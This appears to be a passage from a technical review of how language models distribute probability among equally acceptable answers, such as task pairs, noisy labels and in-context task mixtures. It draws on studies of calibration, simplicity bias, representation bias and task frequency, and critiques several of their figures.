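Here $\approx_\varepsilon$ means that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most $\varepsilon$. This limit is loose in the cat experiment, and the match was closer than the conjecture requires. The classifier's error on the ten original classes is about 4%, while a model that ignored the false labels would be only 0.03 away from the data, because cats are a tenth of the images and 30% of them have the wrong label.

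The conjecture has been proved for one method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training input. If cats are distinguishable, the nearest neighbour of a new cat is almost always another cat. Since 30% of the training cats have the label "object", about 30% of new cats get that label too, provided that the neighbours are typical inputs. If the distribution of neighbours is within $\delta$ of the distribution of ordinary inputs, the label distributions match to within $\varepsilon + \delta$.

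The effect disappears in methods that take a majority vote, such as an ensemble of networks, because most training cats have the label "animal". It also disappears if training stops before the network fits the false labels, or if the network can't tell cats from dogs. A simple fully connected network, with an error of about 37% on the ten classes, did not reproduce the pattern.

Theorists have since proved results about how much total error noisy labels cause. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) introduced the term *tempered overfitting* for models whose error on new inputs settles above the best possible level as training data grows. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proved that some two-layer networks behave this way, and *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, 2024) proved the same for deeper networks whose weights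 take only two values. Total error doesn't determine which inputs the errors fall on, so Nakkiran and Bansal's claim about groups remains a conjecture for neural networks.

### Final labels and probabilities

The conjecture concerns the labels a classifier chooses, not the probabilities it assigns to them. A classifier that labels 30% of cats as objects and the rest as animals, each with complete certainty, satisfies it perfectly. But if the right probabilities for every cat are 30% object and 70% animal, this classifier's average distance from them is 0.42.

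Many models taken together can still reproduce the right proportions for a single image. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 simple classifiers on different random samples of 5,000 handwritten digits, after relabelling 40% of the zeros as ones. For each new digit, they compared the share of classifiers that chose each label with the true proportions. The average distance between the two was only 0.036.

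*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that calibration carries over to new inputs under a stronger condition. Roughly, the model's confidence must relate to the labels in the same way on new inputs as on training inputs. A model that has memorised noisy labels can't meet this condition. It predicts every training label correctly with full confidence, but on new cats it would be just as confident and match a freshly drawn noisy label only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

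### What the conjecture predicts for task pairs

For a task pair, the task that the model attempts can be treated as the label. The simplest feature puts every input in one group, which any model can trivially recognise, so the conjecture predicts that even a poor model will get the overall label proportions right. Nakkiran and Bansal tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 with very uneven classes. Their classifiers had error rates between 9% and 41%, but all assigned the ten labels in roughly the same proportions as the training set.

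If T5-base behaved the same way after training on a balanced dataset, it would attempt antonyms and entailments about equally often. The gap between 13% and 8% would then come from how well it does each task rather than how often it attempts each one.

The conjecture also predicts matching within smaller groups, but only if the model can recognise them. Suppose 90% of words that came into English from Latin are paired with a synonym in training, compared with 10% of other words, and the two groups are the same size. A model that can recognise the words from Latin should attempt synonyms at those two rates, while one that can't should attempt them about half the time for every word.

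These predictions are extrapolated from classifiers with a fixed list of labels. T5-base has to produce a word, and its prompt-tuned versions never fully fitted their training data. Pretraining is another difference, although one of Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments started from a pretrained network. They trained it to predict which celebrities in a set of photographs had been labelled "attractive". It was wrong about 20% of the time, but the share of people it labelled attractive was about right within groups such as people wearing heavy make-up.

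Results for dog breeds show how a lack of competence can look like a preference, in this case against terriers. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs in ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes. AlexNet, an early image network, classified 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, and the weaker BagNet8 classified 19.2% as terriers. AlexNet also confused dogs with non-dogs, in either direction, in 1.6% of all images, and BagNet8 did so in 2.8%. If half of these errors were missed dogs, AlexNet missed about 7% of dogs and BagNet8 about 12%. Missing terriers at the same rate as other dogs would lower their share to 20.9% for AlexNet and 19.7% for BagNet8, which accounts for nearly all of the shortfall.

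### Numbers written as words

In the more recent *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) tested output probabilities directly. They built a language from the numbers between zero and two million, written out in English (for example, "one hundred and nine"), and gave every number a probability. They drew a training sample a tenth the size of the language and used it to train a GPT-2-style model with 6.3 million parameters from scratch. Fewer than 1% of the strings the model generated were malformed, so it put little probability on strings outside the language.

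The experiment was repeated with several target distributions. In two of them, the probabilities rise and fall in a wave as the numbers increase. One wave repeats every ten numbers, so numbers with the same last digit, such as "twelve" and "thirty two", have the same probability. The other repeats every three numbers, so the model would have to work out the remainder after dividing by three.

| Target distribution | Estimated KL divergence, early in training | At the end of training |
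|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Rising steadily | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Wave repeating every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Wave repeating every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |
| Binomial (concentrated near one million) | 82.1 | 24.9 |

The model learned the wave of ten almost perfectly and didn't learn the wave of three at all, as Nakkiran and Bansal's idea predicts. Here the idea holds for probabilities instead of final labels. A larger model might learn to find the remainder, and then it should be able to match the wave of three too.

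Ranga and colleagues write that the model fell back on a uniform distribution for the wave of three. But an exactly uniform model would score only about 0.21 on their estimator, so this model's probabilities must also have varied in ways unrelated to the target. It may have memorised some of its training numbers. The estimator takes half the average squared difference between the log probabilities, which is close to the KL divergence only when the distributions are similar, so its figures for the binomial distribution are unreliable. In the paper's plots, the model follows the binomial distribution closely.

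Even a model trained on every number in the language gave far too much probability to short numbers that also appear inside longer ones, and "one" had the highest probability of all. About 1.1 million of the numbers begin with "one", so under a uniform distribution the model should stop after an initial "one" only once in 1.1 million times. But numbers in the training data often end in "one", as in "two hundred and one", and the model seems to partly apply this pattern at the start of a number. Giving "one" a hundred times its proper probability would take up only 0.005% of the total, so training puts little pressure on the model to correct the error.

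### Sentences with known probabilities

To get closer to ordinary text than lists of numbers, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used one language model to generate data for others. They trained GPT-2 medium from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output at temperature 0.85 as an artificial language. They could then use this model to compute the exact probability of any sentence in the language.

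They then trained new models on a million of these sentences and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models were three sizes of GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older kind of network. If $p_L$ is the probability in the language and $p_M$ is the trained model's probability, the error for a sentence $x$ is

$$\text{error}(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_L(x)$$

An error of zero is a perfect match, and an error of −0.69 means the model gives the sentence half its true probability.

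GPT-2 medium's error on training sentences reached zero around the fifth pass through the data, for both common and rare sentences. On new sentences, the error stayed below zero throughout training. It was furthest below zero for the rarest sentences, and the difference between rare and common sentences did not shrink.

The average error on new sentences must be negative for any imperfect model, because it equals the negative KL divergence. The experiment shows that the underestimation is worse for rare sentences and persists after the model has matched the training sentences.

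The match on training sentences is also less impressive than it sounds, because giving these sentences more than their true probability would lower the training loss further. A model that had fully memorised the million training sentences would give each a probability of about one in a million, which has a natural logarithm of −13.8. The paper's sample sentences from this language have true log probabilities between −17 and −87. An error of zero therefore probably means that the model had memorised just enough to cancel out the underestimation it shows on new sentences.

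Pham and colleagues trained models on contradictory facts. On average, the models split probability almost evenly between the contradictory answers, but they still gave 15% to 31% of it to other answers, even for facts in the training data.

Rare sentences tend to be long, so small errors on each token could add up to a large error for the sentence. LeBrun and colleagues checked this by multiplying the average error per token by sentence length. The actual errors on long sentences were larger than this calculation predicted, so length is only part of the explanation.

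Training new models on 60 fresh batches of 500,000 sentences (30 million in total) reduced the underestimation at first, but it then levelled off for most sentences. GPT-2 medium's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among at each step) fell from 25.4 to 21.6. A publicly available GPT-2 medium, already pretrained on ordinary text, reached 20.9 after fine-tuning on just the original million sentences. It still underestimated the probabilities of most new sentences, and those of rare sentences most of all.

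The missing probability had not gone to common sentences, so the researchers looked for it elsewhere. They made 30 random changes to each test sentence, one after another, by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. This produced 15 million strings, most of them ill-formed. The model gave roughly the right probability to strings with a few changes and too much to strings with many. It also overestimated the probability of sequences of randomly chosen tokens. Each of these strings is extremely improbable, but there are so many of them that small excesses can add up to a large total.

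The same effect may partly explain T5-base's 79% outside mass. If acceptable entailments tend to be rarer strings than acceptable antonyms, they could also lose more of their probability. No one has tested this on task pairs.

### Too much variety or too little

The models in LeBrun and colleagues' experiments spread probability too widely, but other models concentrate it too much. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 dataset sizes, for each of two artificial languages. They measured variety by the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the same distribution are identical, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. Models trained from scratch produced too much variety with the smallest datasets and too little with most of the larger ones.

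Random variation between training runs is one reason a model's answers can vary too little. Suppose half of the runs end with a 60/40 split between two answers and half with a 40/60 split. The average across runs is even, but two answers drawn from the same run agree 52% of the time instead of 50%. If one trained model favours one task of a pair, that is therefore weak evidence of a consistent preference, which would require the same task to lead across repeated runs.

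Skobelev and colleagues also prove that these agreement rates differ between the model and the data by at most the square root of the KL divergence. If a model gets close enough to its data in cross-entropy loss, its answers must therefore vary about as much as the data's.

### Errors that grow with length

When a model writes a long text, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one. In training, this input always comes from real text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied the consequences with a test that Braverman and colleagues had introduced in 2020. The test compares a model's average loss on its own text, which is its *entropy*, with its average loss on human text. The model $\hat p$ is *entropy calibrated* if the two are equal:

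$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}[-\ln \hat p(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}[-\ln \hat p(y)]$$

Here $p^*$ is the distribution of human text. A model that matches this distribution passes the test, but some models that don't match it also pass. For example, if there are only two answers, a model that always splits evenly passes because its entropy and loss are both $\ln 2$, even if the data are split 90/10. On balanced data, the test detects a skew. A model that splits 62/38 has an entropy of 0.664 nats and a loss of 0.723 nats, so it is overconfident.

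The experiment covered 19 models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. Each model continued Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems, starting from 128 tokens of real text. The loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy on the models' own text rose with length to well above that loss.

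Larger models were barely better at this for prose, though they improved moderately for code. Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of text in which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. They assume that generation goes off course when the model produces an item that it saw only once in training. With $m$ training examples, the probability of this at each step is proportional to

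$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33 and a thousand times as much data cuts the probability by a factor of ten. For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the probability hardly falls, because a larger dataset keeps adding new rare items. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a related result from statistics, in which the share of examples that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next example will be new.

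| Text | Predicted exponent | Measured, older models (Llama 2, Pythia) | Measured, newer models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The measured exponents describe how the gap between entropy and loss changes with model size, so the comparison assumes that larger models get proportionally more data. The agreement is fairly good, but it is based on only three datasets. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap by a factor of ten would take ten billion times as much data.

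This kind of error can't explain much of the mismatch in T5-base, because an antonym is only a few tokens long. It is more likely to matter for task pairs with long answers, such as worked solutions to math problems.

Instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both reduce the entropy of generated text, but they also increase the loss on human text, which means the model covers less of what people write. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the entropy was lower than the loss. Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each possible next token according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be after it. They consider it impractical because it needs a separate predictor of that uncertainty for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text.

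## Why easier answers gain probability during training

The cross-entropy loss doesn't itself reward a model for favouring the easier task. Suppose each word has one acceptable answer per task. With a task share of $s$ for the easier task and competences $c_e$ and $c_h$, the model's average loss on balanced data is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(s\,c_e) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big((1-s)\,c_h\big)$$

The logarithms separate task share from competence, so the loss is lowest at $s = 0.5$ however bad the model is at the harder task. (A reward for acceptable answers would instead be highest if the model attempted only the easier task.) An uneven task share must therefore have another cause, such as the model's state before fine-tuning or the path that training takes. Why the model learns one task better than the other is a separate question. Some of the proposed causes would affect task share, and others competence.

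### A preference that training has not finished removing

In its simplest form, Li and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining leaves the model favouring antonyms, and limited training on balanced data removes only part of this preference. A toy calculation with one adjustable number illustrates what that would look like, though it does not model T5-base.

Let $z$ be the log-odds of the antonym over the other answer, so that the antonym's probability is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. An even split has $z = 0$, and a 90% preference has $z = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. Each antonym in the data pushes $z$ up and each answer of the other kind pushes it down. On a balanced dataset, the average slope of the loss is

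$$\frac{dL}{dz} = \sigma(z) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\frac{z}{2}$$

If training follows this slope downhill in very small steps, then $dz/dt = -\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(z/2)$, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. Integrating gives

$$\sinh\frac{z}{2} = \sinh\frac{z_0}{2}\; e^{-t/4}$$

where $z_0$ is the log-odds before training.

| Time $t$ | Antonym's probability, starting at 90% | Excess loss (nats) | Antonym's probability, starting at 99% |
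|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.511 | 99% |
| 4 | 72% | 0.108 | 94% |
| 8 | 59% | 0.016 | 78% |
| 12 | 53% | 0.002 | 62% |

By $t = 8$, a model that started with a 90/10 split has removed 97% of its excess loss but still splits its answers 59/41. The correction slows because the gradient on $z$ shrinks as the split approaches even. Close to an even split, the log-odds halve about every 2.8 units of time and never quite reach zero.

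The toy model reaches 50% if training continues, so this explanation works only if training stops early. Li and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes through the data. They also used AdamW, an optimiser that scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so it doesn't slow down in the same way when the gradients get small. Every example in the dataset affects the same overall preference, so training should correct that preference early.

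A real model's preference also varies from word to word. If it gives antonyms 90% probability for half of the words and 10% for the other half, the pushes on a shared $z$ cancel out and the uneven splits for individual words can survive, but they wouldn't give the easier task a lead on average. Memorisation is a more promising way to defend the explanation, because a model that has memorised every training answer gets almost no gradient to correct its preference on new words.

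A preference left over from pretraining therefore seems more plausible after short training runs than after long ones. Chen's experiment with two mathematical conventions is closer to the toy case. After three passes through a balanced dataset, the convention that pretraining had not favoured was still about five percentage points below 50%.

### The order in which models learn tasks

Li and colleagues trained T5-base on 1,000 examples of each atomic task and tracked its accuracy on those examples. The model memorised lexical relations such as antonyms first, then facts, then random word pairs. With fine-tuning, it eventually reached perfect accuracy on all three categories, taking about 20,000 updates for random pairs. With prompt-tuning, it didn't reach 100% on any of them and needed more than 200,000 updates to make real progress on random pairs.

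The order of learning could explain a gap between the tasks. While the model has learned most of the antonyms but few of the entailments, it will put more probability on acceptable antonyms, even if it attempts both tasks equally often. This gap closes on training words once the model has memorised all the answers, but it may never close on new words, because memorising the entailments in the training set doesn't guarantee that the model can produce correct ones for new words.

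The curves don't show that this happened in the task-pair experiment, because they compare whole categories and most of the pairs combine two tasks from the same category. For example, they don't show whether T5-base learned antonyms before entailments. Li and colleagues also use "easy" inconsistently. They introduce the task-pair experiment as a test of bias towards labels that are "easy" in the sense of their memorisation experiment, but then rank the tasks by accuracy on held-out inputs. These two measures can give different results, as they do for random pairs.

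An appendix examines why some relations are quicker to learn. For each atomic task, the answers were shuffled among the inputs, so that "large" might be paired with the antonym of "early", and a model could only memorise the pairs. The pretrained model memorised these shuffled pairs faster than a model without pretraining did, so pretraining helps with learning new associations. It memorised the true pairs faster still, which suggests that it was partly retrieving relations it already knew. Both results held for fine-tuning and prompt-tuning.

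With fine-tuning, shuffled lexical and factual pairs were even harder to memorise than random pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that a model adapts more easily to arbitrary answers than to answers that contradict what it has already learned. That may be right, but the random tasks also always have one-word answers, while factual answers include long names.

The shuffling experiment comes closest in the paper to changing a task's difficulty while keeping its inputs and answers fixed, but it involved training on one task at a time and measured only accuracy. Training a model on an even mixture of true and shuffled pairs for the same words would directly test the link between difficulty and probability. Both answers to each word would come from the same list, so if the true answer consistently remained more probable on those training words, that would be good evidence that prior knowledge makes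 the split uneven.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test of writing styles using invented facts. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 fictional people, each with two contradictory sets of facts. For each person, five texts gave one set in one style, such as a newspaper's, and five gave the other set in a different style, such as a novel's. They then counted how often the model gave each version the higher probability.

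| Styles compared | How often the first style's version had the higher probability |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

Models trained on one style at a time learned facts faster from newspaper-style and scientific texts and recalled them more accurately. These easier styles also won more often in balanced conflicts. Each fact had only one rival, so the wrong answers couldn't have lost by splitting their probability. However, the score counts only wins, so it doesn't show how uneven the probabilities were.

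Speed of learning may not be the cause, either. The study also attributed facts to invented newspapers, for which the model could have no existing preference. When other texts supported two of these sources equally often, the preference score stayed close to 50%. When one source had more support, the model favoured it, even for people whose facts no other text confirmed. The model may therefore have learned during pretraining that formal texts usually agree with other texts, which might explain both the faster learning and the higher probability. The preference for newspapers over social media also grew with model size in the Pythia family of open models, which would be odd if a lack of capacity caused the preference.

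### Simplicity bias

Machine learning researchers have a more general name for the tendency to learn easy things first. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple functions before complicated ones, or instead of them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data. The description has two parts, the model itself and whatever the model fails to predict. For a model $p$ and $N$ examples, the length that matters is

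$$\text{length}(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here $D(p)$ is the average KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. A complicated model costs more to describe but saves something on every example. It becomes the better choice when

$$N > \frac{\text{length}(\text{complicated}) - \text{length}(\text{simple})}{D(\text{simple}) - D(\text{complicated})}$$

To test this, Marty and colleagues trained image networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. The digit's colour also hinted at the answer, and was simpler to use but less reliable than its shape. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. In other versions, networks switched from shape to a set of watermarks that were more informative but took more memorising. Across all versions, the dataset sizes at which networks switched correlated with the predicted sizes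 at 0.976. The switch was gradual, whereas the formula predicts a sudden one.

The formula suggests why a model might be bad at the harder of two tasks. Suppose a model can already produce antonyms, and learning entailments would add 5,000 bits to its description but save an average of 2 bits per example. Learning entailments then shortens the total encoding only if there are more than 2,500 examples. With fewer, the best compressor is a model that can produce antonyms but only guess at entailments. It should still attempt each task half of the time, because a 50/50 split takes almost no bits to describe. Simplicity bias in this sense explains low competence at the harder task, but not a preference against it.

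This explanation also implies that the gap should shrink as the dataset grows. Li and colleagues trained T5-base on both 32 examples and full datasets, but competence rises with more data, so comparing the raw probability masses wouldn't show whether the model favoured the easier task less. Their tasks also differ from colour and shape. Colour and shape both predict the same label, so a network can drop one and use the other, whereas a model trained on antonyms and entailments needs both to predict its data.

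Marty and colleagues estimate a model's description length from the extra loss it accumulates while still learning. A model is simple, in their sense, if a network learns it from few examples. Pretraining can therefore make a complicated relation "simple" by teaching it to the network in advance. This fits the finding that T5-base memorised true pairs faster than shuffled ones. It also means that the simplicity of antonyms or entailments depends on what the network has already learned.

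Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, study the order of learning in a simplified transformer, building on earlier theory. The loss falls in sudden drops, with long flat stretches in between, and at each drop the model learns one more feature of its input. If $v$ is the strength with which the model uses a feature and $\lambda$ is the feature's variance in the data, then early in training

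$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. Starting from a small value $v_0$, the model takes a time of about $\tau/(\lambda^2 v_0)$ to learn the feature. A feature with half the variance therefore takes four times as long. The "simple" features in this theory are the ones that vary most in the data, which has little to do with how complicated they are.

The authors then fine-tuned four small language models on mathematics problems, repeating the examples that a smaller model had been slow to learn. This raised accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms. The result suggests that the order of learning affects what a model has learned by the end of training, but they didn't measure how the models divided probability between acceptable answers. In a task pair, repeating the harder examples would also unbalance the dataset and so change the target distribution.

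### Easy features dominate a model's internal state

A model can learn two features equally well and still devote more of its internal activity to one of them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output reported an easy feature, the value of one particular input, and another reported a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network got both right on every new list.

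The researchers then measured how much of the variation in activity in the last layer before the outputs each feature accounted for. The easy feature accounted for far more than the hard one. The easy feature's contribution kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, and grew most while the network was getting better at the hard feature.

To test whether the easy feature dominated only because networks learned it first, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap in activity between the two features, but the easy one still accounted for more. Part of the remaining gap came from the measurement, because a network can compute whether a sum is odd in many ways and may represent the intermediate steps instead of the final result. When the researchers counted all activity related to the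 four inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in those that had learned both together.

Transformers showed similar biases on sequences of letters. Features that the transformer reported earlier in its output had stronger representations, and in experiments on English sentences, so did features with more possible values. One type of image network, however, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some of the small networks also slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with both the optimiser Adam and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

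None of this shows a skew in output probability, because the output layer can make up for a weak representation. If the easy feature changes an internal activation by 1 and the output weight is 5, the log-odds change by 5. If the hard feature changes its activation by 0.1, a weight of 50 has the same effect. If the log-odds start at zero, both outputs end up with a probability of 99.3%. The two features also had separate outputs, so a higher probability for one did not lower the other, whereas antonyms and entailments share a total probability of 100%.

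A strong representation could still matter when a model adapts to new data. If gradient descent updates only the output weight, the weight changes in proportion to the activation. The log-odds are the weight times the activation, so an activation ten times as large changes them a hundred times as fast for the same error. This could give the easier task a head start in fine-tuning, which could last if training is short. Testing this would require measuring both the representations and the probabilities in a model trained on a task pair.

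### Frequent tasks and easy tasks

A task may also be easier for a model because the model's pretraining text contains more examples of it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this with seven pairs of tasks in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). Each pair has one task that is common in internet text and a rare variant that they considered equally complex. Two of the pairs use *shift ciphers*, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet.

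| Type of task | Common variant | Rare variant |
|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher (encoding and decoding) | Shift of 13 | Shift of 12 |
| Pig Latin (encoding and decoding) | Add "-ay" to each word | Add "-uv" to each word |
| Acronyms | Join the first letters of the words | Join the second letters |
| Linear function | $\tfrac{9}{5}x + 32$ (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | $\tfrac{7}{5}x + 31$ |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order |

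The five models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, generally did better on the common variants than on the rare ones, except where they failed at both. GPT-4 correctly decoded at least half of the messages at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large collection of web text, but fewer than 3% at any other shift. In such text, a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common as a shift of 12, and alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order.

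Task frequency affected accuracy even between near-identical tasks. Versions of Pig Latin differ only in the syllable they add to words that start with a vowel. In a large public training corpus, McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions of the version with "-way", 46 with "-ay", 26 with "-yay", 8 with "-hay" and none with "-say". The models' accuracy at encoding sentences in each version tended to follow this order.

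These experiments measure competence, because the prompt specifies the task. They don't show that a model would use a shift of 13 rather than 12 if the prompt allowed either. For a pair of tasks, they suggest that the model will more often produce an acceptable answer to the more common one.

They also show why "frequent" and "easy" aren't synonyms. A shift of 12 is no more complicated than a shift of 13, but it is much harder for GPT-4 if difficulty is measured by accuracy. Li and colleagues also rank tasks by accuracy, so their easier task could be simpler, more common, or both. They didn't count how often antonyms and entailments occur in T5's pretraining text, so simplicity or frequency could explain the 13% and 8%. Lampinen and colleagues separated the two properties in one experiment, with two easy and two hard features. One of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other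 in 10%. Rarity and difficulty both weakened a feature's representation.

The frequency of the answer matters as well as that of the task. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

If a model is certain which output fits the input, how common each output is makes no difference. If it is unsure, it tends to favour the more common one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages whose letters had been shifted by 13 when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. In one case it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted", which made the sentence more ordinary but wrong. A model that is unsure about an entailment could similarly give more probability to a common word that doesn't fit than to a rare word that does.

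Training for reasoning reduces the effect of task frequency. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before it answers. The model was about equally accurate on common and rare variants of a task, but the gap between them came back when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort lists in which every word started with "i". It also used more tokens on some rare variants. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but the second letters took far more tokens. Later models may solve both variants every time, so a test of them would need harder versions or a measure of effort such as token count.

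Other work also finds differences between common and rare Caesar cipher shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for generating better instructions that helped models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B most on the less common shifts. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) had GPT-4o encode and decode texts at shifts of 3, 6 and 9, of which 3 is the best known because Julius Caesar used it.

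| GPT-4o's accuracy | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Encoding English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Decoding nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

With nonsense words, the advantage of the common shift disappears. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how particular English words look after a shift of 3. If so, its advantage was limited to words it had already seen in that cipher.

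## Equal mixtures of tasks within a prompt

A balanced mixture can also be given to a model in its prompt. Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples without any change to their parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. Suppose a prompt lists twenty countries with their capitals and twenty with their continents, in random order, and ends with "Italy". Both "Rome" and "Europe" are reasonable continuations, and an evaluator can measure the probability the model assigns to each. Because there is no fine-tuning, stopping training too early or memorising the training set can't explain a preference for one task. Any preference must come from the pretrained model or from how it uses the examples.

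Xiong and colleagues seem to have done the first systematic study of this, released in 2024 and published in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference. The sum-over-tasks formula used earlier also comes from that study. Li, Wei and colleagues had already compared two kinds of network on mixed prompts in a 2024 workshop poster, *Can Mamba In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?*, but they studied how well the networks perform.

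### Four sets of tasks

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four sets of tasks. Each prompt contained 20 random examples of every task in the set, in random order, followed by one query. They ran 100 prompts per set. For each query, they computed the probability of each task's correct answer and labelled the remaining probability "other" (the outside mass).

| Input | Tasks mixed in the prompt | Even share per task | Reported result |
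|---|---|---|---|
| A sum, such as "91 + 83" | Answer in digits, English, French or Spanish | 25% | Llama-3 preferred digits, Qwen-1.5 preferred English, GPT-3.5 had no strong preference |
| A country | Capital, continent, name in capital letters | 33% | GPT-3.5 strongly preferred the capital |
| Two numbers joined by "@" | Copy the first, copy the second, add them | 33% | Very little outside mass |
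| A word | First or last letter, in lower or upper case | 25% | Almost nothing on last letters, high outside mass |

In every set, all three models gave noticeable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. No model split its probability evenly across all the sets, although the prompts were balanced.

### Using the outside mass to separate preference from inability

With T5-base, it was impossible to say whether the model attempted entailments less often or just failed at them more often. Some of these prompts allow a much clearer answer. A failed attempt at a task normally ends up in the outside mass, so if $m_i$ is the mass on the correct answer to task $i$ and $o$ is the outside mass, the task share $s_i$ has to satisfy

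$$m_i \le s_i \le m_i + o$$

For antonyms in T5-base, this range runs from 13% to 92%. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave 52% to the answer in digits and 13%, 11% and 22% to the answers in the three languages. These add up to 98%, so between 52% and 54% of attempts were in digits. Even if every wrong answer was a failed attempt at the least probable language, that language's share would be only 13%, about half its share in the prompt, so inability can't explain this skew. This is a single prompt, but the model also preferred digits overall.

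It is less clear that models prefer the *easier* task. Writing a sum in digits is probably easier than writing it in French, since the model has to find the same number either way. But Qwen-1.5 preferred English words to digits, and GPT-3.5 preferred naming a country's capital to copying the country's name in capital letters, though copying seems no harder. These judgements of difficulty are guesses, because Xiong and colleagues did not rank the tasks by how accurately each model does them alone. Still, if models favoured the easier task, the three models would probably have agreed more than they did.

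The last-letter tasks are closer to the T5-base case. Xiong and colleagues call them "harder", and a plausible reason is that models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. With so much outside mass, the models may have attempted these tasks and failed, or hardly attempted them. To find out, one could check whether the other strings are mostly wrong letters, or measure how often the model succeeds when the prompt contains only last-letter examples.

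Yang and colleagues ran that second kind of control on a different pair of tasks. Each example in their prompts gave a list of two numbers and an answer. In some prompts, the examples fitted both "pick the first number" and "pick the even number", such as 2 for [2, 5] and 4 for [4, 3]. The model picked the even number in 0% of cases after these prompts, although it could do the task, since it followed the even-number rule in 94% of cases when the examples fitted only that rule. Picking the first number is presumably easier, so this is the best evidence from prompts for the pattern that Li and colleagues described. However, accuracy counts only the top answer, so the even number could have had a substantial probability without ever being the top answer. A prompt full of ambiguous examples also differs from one with equal numbers of clear examples for each task.

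### An even split from a small model

Xiong and colleagues found the most even split in a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on eight retrieval tasks. The input was a string of eight different characters, and each task was to return the character at one position. Each training prompt contained examples of only one task, picked at random. They then tested the model on prompts that mixed examples of returning the second character with examples of returning the sixth. When each task supplied half of the examples, the model gave each answer a probability of roughly 50%, and when the proportions changed, the probabilities changed with them. A model trained to add a number from 0 to 9 to its input behaved the same way on prompts that mixed adding 2 with adding 6.

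These tasks are useful because they are about equally difficult. A model that can return the second character can almost certainly return the sixth, so competence is near 100% for both and each answer's probability is close to its task's share of the mixture. The training data also presented every task equally often, so task frequency did not bias the model toward any of them.

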